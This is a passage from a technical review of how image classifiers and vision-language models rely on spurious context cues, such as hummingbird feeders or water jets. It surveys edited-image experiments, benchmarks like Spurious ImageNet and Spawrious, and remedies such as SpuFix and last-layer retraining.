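An edited copy of an image keeps the viewpoint, the lighting and the rest of the scene, so any change in the network's prediction must come from the edit. But an edit changes more than the object. A grey box hides everything inside it and adds a shape that was not in the training images. In-painting, in which a second network fills the gap with plausible background, looks more natural but can leave behind the object's shadow or reflection. Even a perfect fill changes the layout, for example by leaving a bedroom with an unusually large empty space where the bed was. Pasted objects can have the wrong size, lighting or position.

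Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, mostly used grey boxes to cover objects and checked whether the boxes themselves caused their results. Covering an object changed the prediction for another object only 10.0% of the time on average, so the boxes alone are unlikely to explain the cases they studied, in which the prediction changed at least 40% of the time. They also found the expected differences in accuracy between unedited photographs with and without the object.

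Shetty and colleagues removed objects from images and filled the gaps by in-painting. They argue that their effects aren't artefacts of the filling because removing an object affected only a few specific others, whereas a general flaw in the filling would have affected everything. This argument is less convincing for large objects, because removing them replaces more of the image. The researchers therefore removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, and in their ADE20K experiments they never removed surfaces such as walls, roads and sky.

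### What a scene can lose

Zhou and colleagues' 2014 simplification experiment did include walls. They used an AlexNet trained to distinguish 205 kinds of scene and removed objects from each image one at a time, least important first, until the network misclassified it. The survivors are the objects left in the last version that the network classified correctly.

In a first version, the regions to remove came from automatic segmentation. The bed usually survived in bedrooms and the paintings in art galleries. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the procedure with outlines drawn by people, which let them count the survivors by name:

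| Scene | Objects that survived, with the share of cases |
|---|---|
| bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| art gallery | painting 81%, picture 58% |
| amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

Most of the objects that often survive are class-specific. Pictures are an exception, at least by the 2017 study's count, which found them in 11 of 16 scenes. They still survived in 58% of art galleries, presumably because galleries contain more or larger pictures than living rooms do.

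The low survival rate for walls could mean that walls mislead the network or that they have no effect. The procedure would remove a wall early in either case, because removing it would raise the score for *bedroom* or leave it unchanged. The survival rates can't distinguish these cases, although the individual changes in score could.

The editing technique may also have biased the results against walls. Zhou and colleagues edited the image's gradients, the differences between neighbouring pixels. A plain wall has few such differences, so removing it may hardly change the picture.

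In the 28% of bedrooms where the wall survived, removing it at the last step would have lowered the correct score at least as much as the removal that caused the mistake, so the wall supported the right answer in those stripped-down pictures. The paper gives no figure for floors.

### Objects that networks miss without their companions

In most later experiments with edited images, networks predict objects instead of scenes. The concept is then a companion, another object that often appears with the one being predicted.

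Shetty and colleagues compared two kinds of edited copy. If a classifier for computer mice relies mainly on the mouse, removing the mouse should lower its score more than removing the keyboard. In general, for a photograph $I$ that contains object $c$, the score $S_c$ should satisfy

$$S_c(I - j) \ge S_c(I - c)$$

for every other object $j$ in the photograph, where $I - j$ is the copy without $j$. Their classifier, based on VGG-19, violated this rule for at least one companion in 34% of cases. In one photograph, its score for *keyboard* was 4.67 after the keyboard had gone, but only 1.99 when the keyboard was present and the monitors had gone.

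For mice, the classifier broke the rule in about 95% of cases, although its average precision on ordinary photographs was 0.88. The test is strict, because a classifier fails if even one other object in the photograph has too much influence. With four other objects, a classifier that assigned scores at random would fail 80% of the time.

They also used ADE20K to test a network that labels every pixel of an image. Removing a car noticeably changed the labelling of the road in 21% of cases and of the sidewalk in 22%. On unedited photographs with cars, the network's IoU was 0.86 for roads and 0.67 for sidewalks, compared with 0.68 and 0.40 on those without cars. The network apparently used cars to tell roads from sidewalks. Removing a plant often made the network label its pot a trash can, but that is a reasonable answer for an empty pot.

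Singh and colleagues used no edited images. They searched COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO with 171 categories, for the companion $z$ that each category $b$ depended on most:

$$\text{bias}(b,z) = \frac{\text{average probability of } b \text{ in images with } b \text{ and } z}{\text{average probability of } b \text{ in images with } b \text{ but not } z}.$$

A ratio of 3 means the network gives the object three times the probability when its companion is present. Skis, for example, appear with a person in 2,209 images and without one in 29. For the 20 most biased categories, a ResNet-50 had an mAP of 66.2% on images with the usual companion and 24.5% without it.

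That gap probably exaggerates the effect of the companion, because average precision also depends on how rare the object is. A detector might find 80% of all skis and also falsely detect skis in 1% of 40,000 photographs without them, giving 400 false alarms. If 1,000 other photographs contain skis, 67% of its detections are correct, but if only 15 do, 3% are correct, even though it finds the same share of skis. Images of an object without its usual companion are rarer, so average precision would be lower on them for this reason alone if the two test sets had similar numbers of images without the object.

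Plumb and colleagues avoid this problem in their main example by counting only photographs that contain a tennis racket. Their ResNet18 detected the racket in 86.6% of the photographs with people and 41.2% of those without. When they covered the people in photographs that had both people and a racket, the prediction changed 63% of the time.

### Companions that carry no information

Plumb and colleagues tested about 2,700 pairs of objects in COCO and found 29 in which covering the companion changed the prediction at least 40% of the time. These are some of them:

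| Predicted object | Companion | Companion's frequency in all images | Its frequency in images with the predicted object |
|---|---|---|---|
| tennis racket | person | 54% | 99% |
| tie | person | 54% | 95% |
| fork | dining table | 10% | 76% |
| frisbee | dog | 4% | 24% |
| tie | cat | 4% | 1% |
| toothbrush | person | 54% | 54% |

The companions range from very common to rare, so how common an object is doesn't explain its influence. In most rows, the companion appears much more often with the predicted object than in general, so by the log-likelihood ratio it is evidence for that object, although a cat is evidence against a tie.

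The toothbrush is the most interesting case for the 2017 claim. People are no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in others, so their presence alone shouldn't affect an ideal classifier's answer. Yet covering them changed the network's answer at least 40% of the time. One possible reason is that the network uses a combination, such as a toothbrush near a mouth, which can be informative even if the presence of people isn't. The editing could also be responsible, because in a close-up of someone brushing their teeth, a box over the person would cover most of the picture.

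For 13 pairs of objects, Plumb and colleagues chose training images to vary how often the two objects appeared together, from almost never to almost always. For five of the pairs, the network barely relied on one object to recognize the other, even when the two nearly always appeared together. Co-occurrence frequencies therefore show what a network could gain from using a concept, but they don't determine whether the network will use it.

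### Repairing a network with edited photographs

Edited photographs can also serve as training data. Shetty and colleagues added copies with one object removed and labelled each copy with the remaining objects. In a stricter version, they also penalised violations of the rule above, which reduced the violation rate from 34% to 25% overall and from 95% to about 36% for mice. The mAP on ordinary photographs stayed at 0.60.

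Plumb and colleagues choose their edits so that the companion stops being informative. In an invented training set of 200 images, 90 contain both a racket and a person, 10 only a racket, 10 only a person and 90 neither. A person then makes a racket 90% likely. The method makes the following copies and keeps the originals:

1. In 40 copies of images with both, it covers the person, and in another 40 it covers the racket.
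2. In 40 copies of images with neither, it pastes in a racket, and in another 40 it pastes in a person.

Each of the four groups now has 90 images, so the presence of a person no longer helps predict whether there is a racket. Half of the copies with a grey box contain a racket, as do half of those with a pasted object, so the network can't use traces of editing to predict the racket instead. Plumb and colleagues calculate that removing one of the objects at random, as Shetty and colleagues do, would give groups of 90, 55, 55 and 110 images. A racket would then still appear in 62% of the images with a person and 33% of those without one.

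Singh and colleagues change the training procedure instead of the photographs. They split the features before the final layer into two halves. When skis appear without a person, training replaces the second half with its recent average, so only the first half can learn from the image. Training also gives these rare images more weight, about 8.7 times as much for skis. Otherwise, both halves learn together.

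This table compares the repairs on ordinary tests and on harder tests where the companion is missing or uninformative. The first two rows show IoU, and the others show average precision in per cent.

| Study | Predicted label | Ordinary test, before and after | Harder test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shetty and colleagues | road pixels | with cars: 0.86, 0.86 | without cars: 0.68, 0.72 |
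| Shetty and colleagues | sidewalk pixels | with cars: 0.67, 0.65 | without cars: 0.40, 0.46 |
| Singh and colleagues | 20 object categories | with companion: 66.2, 66.0 | without companion: 24.5, 28.8 |
| Plumb and colleagues | COCO objects | usual mixture: 64.1, 63.7 | balanced mixture: 46.2, 47.3 |
| Plumb and colleagues | runway or street scene | usual mixture: 95.0, 92.8 | balanced mixture: 48.9, 83.2 |

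The repairs reduce performance only slightly on ordinary photographs, but for object labels they correct only a small part of the problem. Cruder methods do more harm. When Singh and colleagues gave ten times the weight to images without the companion, the score on those images rose to 30.4%, but the score on images with it fell to 60.8%. Removing randomly chosen objects lowered the mean IoU of Shetty and colleagues' pixel-labelling network from 0.377 to 0.320, because in-painting handles large objects badly.

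It is unclear how widely Singh and colleagues' method works. Plumb and colleagues tried it on COCO, where it lowered the balanced score from 46.2% to 44.7%. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2021), which tried to reproduce the original results, had mixed success with animal attributes. For long-legged animals that are not domestic, the original paper reports an improvement from 18.5% to 29.1%, but in the reproduction the score fell from 12.0% to 9.4%. The reproduction did confirm that, for most pairs of attributes, the network does much worse on one attribute when the other, which usually appears with it, is absent.

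### Runways without airplanes

Only the last row of the table has a scene label. Plumb and colleagues selected COCO photographs whose captions mention either a runway or a street, and trained a network to tell the two apart. Covering all the airplanes in a runway photograph changed the network's prediction 50.7% of the time.

In this task, an airplane is a class-specific object. It is excellent evidence for a runway, and relying on it gave the network an average precision of 95.0% on the usual mixture of photographs. On a mixture in which half of the photographs of each class contain airplanes, its average precision was only 48.9%. A class-specific concept can therefore cause mistakes when it is missing from its usual scene or appears in a different one.

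Moving a few objects cannot turn a runway into a street, so the repair had to be simpler. It covered the airplanes with grey boxes in every photograph that had them and pasted airplanes into every photograph that had none. This made airplanes equally common in both classes, but the grey boxes were now as closely associated with runways as the airplanes had been.

The test used only unedited photographs, so the improvement to 83.2% didn't come from the network learning to look for grey boxes. But some combinations, such as a street with an airplane, are rare, and Plumb and colleagues had to search Google Images to give every group at least 30 test images. The improvement also varied considerably between training runs, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. The 50.7% figure is even less certain because an airplane can fill much of a runway photograph, and a grey box over it would hide much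 of the runway too.

### Backgrounds linked to one class or several

With generated images, researchers can choose every combination of object and background. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, such as snow, jungle and beach. A captioning model filtered out pictures without a visible dog. The label is the breed, so the background is always a spurious feature.

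In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background. In the hardest set, 97% of the bulldog images in one training group and 87% in another show a jungle. Dachshunds appear on mountains in the same proportions, and the other two breeds follow the same pattern. The remaining training images of all four breeds show a beach. In the test images, each breed appears only on a background that belonged to another breed in training.

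In the many-to-many version, each pair of breeds shares two backgrounds. In the medium set, bulldogs and dachshunds appear in deserts and on mountains, and labradors and corgis appear on dirt and in the jungle. The background identifies the pair but not the breed within it. In the test, the pairs swap backgrounds, so a network that used only the background would get every answer wrong.

These are the accuracies of an ordinarily trained ResNet50, for which guessing would give 25%:

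| Link between background and breed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-to-one | 77.5% | 76.6% | 71.3% |
| many-to-many | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% |

Networks were right 98% to 99% of the time on test images with the same combinations of dog breed and background as in training, so swapping the backgrounds caused a large drop in accuracy. The networks often chose the breed that had appeared with that background in training. In the hardest one-to-one test, the network mistook bulldogs on mountains for dachshunds. The best of five methods designed to reduce such errors raised average accuracy over the six tests from 70.2% to 77.5%.

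A background shared by two breeds can thus do at least as much harm as one that belongs to a single breed, even though it carries less information. Across the two groups of training images, the one-to-one backgrounds provide about 1.84 of the 2 bits needed to identify the breed, while the many-to-many backgrounds provide only 1 bit. Both kinds are unevenly distributed across the classes.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, though. In the one-to-one version, 3% to 13% of the training images show a breed away from its usual background, which gives the network some reason to learn the dog itself. The many-to-many version has no such exceptions. Lynch and colleagues also chose the sets by how badly an ordinary classifier did on them, and they have no theory of why some are harder. In the hardest one-to-one set, all four breeds share a beach background equally, but the beach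 never appears in the test, so the results don't show whether an evenly shared background misleads a network.

### How people recognise a scene from one object

In *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization*, Wiesmann and Võ (2023) kept one object from each of 240 photographs and removed everything else. They placed each object on a plain grey background and asked students which of 16 kinds of scene it came from. Students who saw the object for one second were right 73.3% of the time, and another group who saw it for 50 milliseconds was right 52.6% of the time. Guessing would give 6.25%. Both groups were much better at telling indoors from outdoors (96.6% and 86.9%), which fits the idea that even an object found in many kinds of scene can be enough to make a broad distinction.

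The second group then rated each object on ten properties, including specificity (the degree to which it occurs only in that kind of scene), frequency (how usual it is there), size, how easily it moves and whether it reveals the layout of the room. Specificity, frequency and the object's size on the screen predicted accuracy best in an analysis that used a method similar to the elastic net, which drops unhelpful predictors. Adding further ratings didn't improve the predictions significantly. People therefore seem to benefit most from objects that are both specific to a scene and common in it.

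Wiesmann and Võ also calculated specificity and frequency from annotated photographs. They defined specificity as the share of an object's occurrences that fall in the scene category, and frequency as how often the object occurs within that category. The students' averaged ratings predicted accuracy better than these statistics did. Statistics from the 16 categories in the experiment predicted it better than statistics from all of ADE20K, which has over 800 categories. This is further evidence that an object's specificity depends on which other categories are considered.

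The students rated the objects after the task, when they knew the correct category, so they might have rated objects as specific because they had found them easy. But the ratings were also the best predictor for the first group, who had not made them. Size and position don't explain the results either. In a third experiment, all objects appeared in the centre at the same size, again for 50 milliseconds, and accuracy rose to 62.1%.

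These experiments don't show whether shared objects mislead people. A chair shown alone may lead to a wrong guess only because it gives too little information, and the picture contains no better clue for it to outweigh. The design could still be useful for networks, because a cut-out needs no in-painting and works for large surfaces. If a network were given only the floor of an airport terminal and consistently predicted *corridor*, that would be direct evidence that the floor favors that label, although the picture would look very unlike the network's training data.

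## Spurious features in ImageNet: tied to one class or shared between classes

In ImageNet's training photographs, hummingbird feeders appear only in the class *hummingbird*. The 2017 uniqueness score would therefore give feeders the highest possible score, and a network that relies on them loses no accuracy on test images from the same source. But networks trained on ImageNet also classify feeders with no bird on them as *hummingbird*. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) searched all 1,000 classes for features that mislead in this way and found 322, some tied to a single class and others shared between classes.

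### Two ways to trigger the wrong class

A spurious feature isn't always harmful. Water is a sensible clue that a picture shows an otter, and people use such context too. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful only if it alone is enough to make a network predict a class whose object is not in the picture. This can happen in two ways.

In a *spurious class extension*, the network associates a feature with one class and then predicts that class wherever the feature appears. For example, it predicts *hummingbird* when it sees feeders, *freight car* when it sees graffiti and *koala* when it sees eucalyptus leaves. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem if feeders appear only with hummingbirds in both the training and test images.

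A *spurious shared feature* occurs in two classes but more often in one of them. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more of the training photographs with a jet show fireboats. The network treats the jet as a sign of a fireboat and labels many fountains *fireboat*. These errors lower test accuracy because *fountain* is also one of the classes.

The empty feeder is a slightly unfair test because ImageNet's usual list has no class for feeders. Any label the network assigns will be wrong, and *hummingbird* is arguably the best one available. The fault is in assigning that label with such high confidence.

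Photographs of bees on a hummingbird feeder avoid this objection, because *bee* is an ImageNet class. Neuhaus and colleagues found such photographs, with no hummingbird in them, that four different networks labelled *hummingbird*. The evidence from the feeder outweighed the bee, even though the bee was in plain view. Both kinds of harmful feature are involved, because the feeder as a whole is tied to hummingbirds, while parts of it imitate flowers, which appear with both hummingbirds and bees.

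### Finding features that no single unit detects

To find such features, Neuhaus and colleagues looked at the layer before the output of a ResNet-50. For each image $x$ and class $k$, they multiplied every unit's response by its weight for the class. These contributions, which form the vector $\psi_k(x)$, add up to the class's logit, apart from a constant.

They then applied principal component analysis to the lists for all training images of the class. This method finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ in which the lists vary most, each at right angles to the others. If some hummingbird photographs contain a feeder, the units that respond to feeders rise and fall together, and one direction can capture them as a group. The contribution of component $l$ to the logit is

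$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{l,j}\Big)\,\big\langle \psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k,\; v_l \big\rangle,$$

where $\bar\psi_k$ is the average list for the class. The logit is the sum of all the $\alpha_l$ plus a constant.

Suppose a network has only a bird unit and a feeder unit. The bird unit contributes 6 to the *hummingbird* logit in a typical hummingbird photograph. The feeder unit contributes 4 in the 15% of photographs with a feeder and 0 in the rest, so its average contribution is 0.6. If the units vary independently, each forms its own component, and a photograph with a feeder has a feeder component of 4 − 0.6 = 3.4.

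To see what a real component detects, the researchers started with a plain grey image and changed its pixels to maximize $\alpha_l$. For one hummingbird component, this produced a feeder without a bird. The technique needs an adversarially robust network, one trained to resist tiny changes to its input, because an ordinary network would produce noise.

For each class, they generated pictures for the 128 components with the greatest variance and kept the ten that the network assigned to the class with the most confidence. A researcher then examined each picture beside the five training photographs with the highest $\alpha_l$ and heat maps of the relevant regions. This took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. A second person checked the 337 components marked as spurious and removed the doubtful ones, leaving 322 in 233 classes.

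### Photographs with the cue but not the object

The researchers tested these features on real photographs. They sorted the nine million images in OpenImages by $\alpha_l$ and looked for ones that contain the feature but not the class object. For hummingbirds, many of the top results were red flowers, partly because OpenImages has few images of hummingbird feeders. The researchers therefore added photographs of feeders from Flickr.

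The resulting test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 features. Two people confirmed that each photograph shows the feature without the object, and at least two of four networks had to label it as that object anyway. Because of this selection, the set shows that such photographs exist, but it can't be used to estimate how often a network would misclassify a random photograph of one of these features.

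A network's score for a class is the probability that it rates a random test image of the class, such as a hummingbird, as more likely to belong to that class than a random photograph of the cue alone. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. These are averages over the 100 classes:

| Network | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious ImageNet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 57.4% | 0.630 |
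| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 21,000 classes, then 1,000 | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | 21,000 classes, then 1,000 | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ViT-L | captioned web images, then 1,000 classes | 88.2% | 0.912 |

The features came from the robust network, but the other networks share the weakness to varying degrees. The comparison may be unfair to the robust network and to ConvNeXt, because the robust network and a smaller ConvNeXt were among the four networks used to select the photographs. A second robust ResNet-50, which was not used in the selection, still scored only 0.651.

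The score also measures only ranking, so a network that gave every empty feeder an 80% probability of being a hummingbird and every real hummingbird 99% would score a perfect 1 even though it mislabelled every feeder.

Pretraining on more classes helped more than the choice of architecture did. The larger version of ImageNet has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it has to distinguish a feeder from a hummingbird. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.943 after training on this version, and still scored 0.910 after further training on the usual 1,000 classes. A feature can therefore be spurious because the dataset has no class for it.

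### Cues that help one class and hurt another

In the earlier *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) measured how much networks benefit from spurious features when the object is present. For each of 232 classes, they took the five units of a robust ResNet-50 that contributed most to that class. Crowd workers judged whether each unit responded to the object, a separate object or the background. They judged 160 of the 1,160 class-unit pairs to be spurious, affecting 93 classes. For *space bar*, *miniskirt* and *seatbelt*, they judged all five units spurious.

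The researchers then used heat maps of these units to add noise to particular regions of photographs:

$$x' = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m).$$

Here $z$ is random noise, $\sigma$ sets its strength, and the mask $m$ is close to 1 where the unit responds and close to 0 elsewhere. They used mild noise that left the content recognisable to people, because blacking out a region would have made the images too unlike the training images.

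An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered this accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. The network depended on water to recognise drakes, even though water is a shared concept that also appears with otters, boats and many other things.

In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature did at least 20 points more damage than noise on some core feature. This criterion is generous because each class has five features and only one pair of spurious and core features has to meet it. Across all the classes studied, noise did about as much damage on spurious regions as on core regions.

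Singla and colleagues give an example in which removing a spurious feature could make the network's prediction worse. A bright flame can hide the match, so the flame may be the best remaining evidence for *matchstick*.

The same feature can also support more than one class. Singla and Feizi found that tree branches can lead to confusion between titis (small monkeys) and juncos (small birds), and food to confusion between plates and ice cream. In another example, a single unit responds to flowers, which are a core feature of *daisy* but a spurious feature of *monarch butterfly*. A flower in a photograph of a monarch could help the network identify the butterfly if most monarchs in its training images were on flowers, or push it towards *daisy* if the flower fills most of the picture.

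### When a stronger cue lowers accuracy

The flower example comes from *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022), which used natural photographs to test how spurious cues affect accuracy. The study drew on annotations for five neural features in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Of these 5,000 class-feature pairs, 630 were spurious, affecting 357 classes.

These totals aren't directly comparable with the 322 features of Neuhaus and colleagues, who counted only features that can trigger a class when its object is absent. Searching unit by unit can also miss a feature. For example, none of the five units for *hummingbird* detected the feeder.

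Wang and colleagues ranked the images of each class by how strongly they contain its spurious cues:

$$\text{spuriosity}(x,c) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S(c)|}\sum_{i\in \mathcal S(c)} \frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}}.$$

$\mathcal S(c)$ is the set of spurious units for class $c$, $r_i(x)$ is the response of unit $i$ to image $x$, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that response within the class. For example, images of otters in rippling water rank high, and images of otters on land rank low. The *spurious gap* is the accuracy on the ten highest-ranked validation images of a class minus the accuracy on the ten lowest.

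All 89 networks they tested had a positive average gap, between about 10 and 30 percentage points. The photographs may differ in other ways, so the missing cue may not account for the entire gap. The gaps varied much more between classes than between networks (the variance was 3.1 times as large), and the gaps across classes had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of networks. This suggests that the training images matter more than the architecture, and that very different networks learn to use a cue if it is useful in the training set.

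In 15.7% of the classes, however, the gap was negative, meaning networks did worse when the cue was prominent. The most striking case is *car wheel*, whose spurious cue is the body of a car. Accuracy was 54.2 points lower on photographs where the car body was prominent. Wang and colleagues call this *spurious feature collision*. The car body is evidence for a wheel, but it is stronger evidence for ImageNet's car classes, so it makes networks more likely to assign photographs of wheels to those classes.

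They report that 63.8% of the spurious features they found are core features of another class, so there are many opportunities for such collisions. That figure may overstate how many concepts the classes share, though. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that with only 2,048 units for 1,000 classes, a unit can count as core for one class and spurious for another even though the images that activate it look quite different.

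Many of the smaller negative gaps could also be due to chance. At 75% accuracy, a single network's gap between two sets of ten photographs has a standard error of about 19 points. Averaging over 89 networks removes only part of this error, because all of them are tested on the same 20 photographs. If the true gap were 15 points in every class and the averages had a standard error of 15 points, about 16% of classes would have a negative gap by chance, roughly the share that Wang and colleagues found. The result for car wheels is much too large to be due to chance.

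Another explanation is that the labels are at fault. If a photograph labelled *car wheel* shows an entire sports car, the answer *sports car* is wrong according to ImageNet but true of the picture. Wang and colleagues checked this with a later set of labels that lists all the ImageNet classes visible in each validation image. Objects of several classes appear in 14% of all validation images. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, they appear in 80% of the images in the top tenth for spuriosity and 8% of those in the bottom tenth. (With 50 validation images per class, that is 20 of 25 images compared with 2 of 25.)

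Ambiguous labels therefore probably account for much of the effect in the most extreme classes. The car body still favoured the car when the network had to choose between two objects that were both present, but the ambiguity affects whether that choice should count as a mistake. Across all classes with gaps below −20 points, 42% of the high-ranking images contain objects of several classes, so errors on the other 58% would need a different explanation. Recalculating the gaps without the ambiguous images would help to separate the two effects.

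The bee on the feeder is stronger evidence of harm than the car wheel, because the image contains no hummingbird and *bee* is the only correct label between *bee* and *hummingbird*.

### Remedies and their side effects

Neuhaus and colleagues correct the logits directly, with a method called SpuFix. For every component marked as spurious, it subtracts the component's positive contribution from the logit of its class:

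$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \mathcal S_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\}.$$

In the example with two units, suppose a bee on a feeder gets 1 from the bird unit and 4 from the feeder unit, for a *hummingbird* logit of 5, while its *bee* logit is 4. SpuFix subtracts the feeder component of 3.4 from the *hummingbird* logit, leaving 1.6, so the prediction changes to *bee*. For a real hummingbird at a feeder, the *hummingbird* logit falls from 10 to 6.6 but is still the highest. Since $\alpha_l$ measures the difference from the class average, SpuFix removes only the part of the feeder's contribution that is above average.

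The method needs no new labels or training. To apply it to another network, the researchers find the direction in that network's contributions that varies most closely with the original component across the class's training images.

Wang and colleagues instead retrain only the final layer, using the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity from each of the 357 affected classes. They stop training once the average gap is below 5 points. The same procedure with randomly chosen images did not close the gap.

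Singla and colleagues change the training of the whole network. They add noise outside the core regions in about half of the training batches, and penalise the network if small changes to pixels there would affect its loss. They measure success by core accuracy, the accuracy on images with noise everywhere except in the core regions.

| Remedy | Network | Reliance on spurious features | Ordinary accuracy |
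|---|---|---|---|
| SpuFix | robust ResNet-50 | spurious score from 0.630 to 0.763 | 57.4% to 56.8% |
| SpuFix | ConvNeXt-L | spurious score from 0.803 to 0.819 | unchanged at 84.8% |
| training on 21,000 classes first | ConvNeXt-L | spurious score from 0.803 to 0.910 | 84.8% to 87.0% |
| retraining the final layer | five networks | gap reduced by 10 to 20 points | down 1 to 3 points |
| noise and penalty outside core regions | ResNet-50 | core accuracy from 52.0% to 63.9% | 74.4% to 75.0% |

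The studies measure reliance differently, so the table doesn't show which remedy is best. SpuFix has almost no side effects on the stronger networks, but it improves them much less than it improves the robust ResNet-50 for which its features were chosen. Some of the correct answers that SpuFix turns wrong were correct only because of a spurious cue. This can happen with photographs labelled *puck* or *balance beam*, where cropping often cuts out the object itself.

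Retraining the final layer may work badly for some classes. For *car wheel*, networks already do better when the cue is weak, so training on more such images could widen the negative gap. The average gap could then be close to zero while individual classes had large gaps in opposite directions.

Of the three corrections, only the method of Singla and colleagues raised ordinary accuracy, but it trains on the same kind of noise that its test uses. The penalty alone, which involves no noise, raised core accuracy by only 2.4 points. The combined method also lowered accuracy on images with noise on the core regions from 12.1% to 9.0%, which suggests that the network came to rely more on the object and didn't merely learn to tolerate noise.

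Results from Singla and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features, but the evidence conflicts for other types of network. Singla and colleagues compared 42 networks by their *relative core sensitivity*, which is the difference between accuracy with noise outside the core regions and accuracy with noise on them, divided by the largest difference possible for a network with the same average accuracy. Convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23, so the transformers seemed to rely more on spurious features. CLIP transformers, which learn from captions, had the lowest values.

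On Spurious ImageNet, by contrast, the transformer ViT-B scored higher than ConvNeXt-L. Wang and colleagues also found that CLIP was more accurate on photographs without the cue than its accuracy on photographs with the cue would predict. The methods test different things, since noise damages a cue while the object is still visible, and Spurious ImageNet shows the cue without the object. The results from natural photographs deserve more weight, because some networks may simply handle noise badly.

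### Do newer models still make these mistakes?

Later tests have made the problem look larger. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) used an image generator to produce pictures of the spurious features. For every class tested except *flagpole*, these pictures fooled four ImageNet classifiers more often than the photographs in Spurious ImageNet did.

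In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps and pasted the objects back at different sizes, either on their own background or on one from another photograph. Changing the background lowered accuracy more when the object was smaller. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 46.6% when the object covered a quarter of the image, and from 38.6% to 8.7% when it covered a sixteenth. A transformer first trained with CLIP was no more robust on the small objects, falling from 44.8% to 7.2%. In one example, ConvNeXt classified a large goldfish correctly, but classified it as a sea lion when the goldfish was smaller.

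Stronger data augmentation, which artificially varies the training images, helped when objects were on their own background, but it lowered accuracy from 46.6% to 36.4% for large objects in the corner of a different background.

Many current systems answer questions about images in words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, asked such models whether they could see a particular object. They had GPT-4 suggest objects that often accompany it, and used a detector to find the photographs where each suggested cue was most and least evident. These are their results for the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet:

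| Model | "Yes" when the object is present: with cue, without cue | "Yes" when the object is absent: with cue, without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4%, 91.7% | 12.1%, 0.5% |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6%, 72.9% | 9.0%, 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7%, 83.8% | 5.2%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0%, 83.3% | 18.8%, 1.9% |

The pattern persists in Qwen3.5, from February 2026. A cue still makes the models better at recognising an object that is present and more likely to report one that is absent. Hosseini and colleagues selected the cue with the largest effect for each model and class, so the figures exaggerate the influence of a typical cue and don't allow a fair comparison between models. They also tested a small version of Qwen3.5, with nine billion parameters, and the largest models of 2026 may do better.

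For the model LLaVA, the strongest cue for *bird* was a feeder. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched a collection of web images for photographs in which a model reports an absent object, and found that water cannons made the model PaliGemma report a fireboat. The search covered 380 kinds of object and three models, and found more than 950,000 such images in over 19,000 groups of similar pictures. Many of these images also misled seven other models. Because the search was designed to find failures, these numbers don't show how common such failures are in everyday use.

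Asking a model about one object tests only whether a cue can make it predict a class when that class's object is absent. The model can answer "yes" for both a fountain and a fireboat, so the question doesn't test whether a shared cue shifts its prediction from one class towards another.

Augustin and colleagues reduced the false reports by fine-tuning PaliGemma on the images they had found. Instructions alone worked less well. When Hosseini and colleagues told three models to concentrate on key details and ignore misleading backgrounds, all three made more false reports when a cue was present. Qwen2-VL's rate rose from 9.5% to 16.4%. Asking the model to describe the image first lowered Qwen2-VL's rate to 4.0%, but it then recognised only 82.3% of the objects shown without their usual cue, down from 91.9%.
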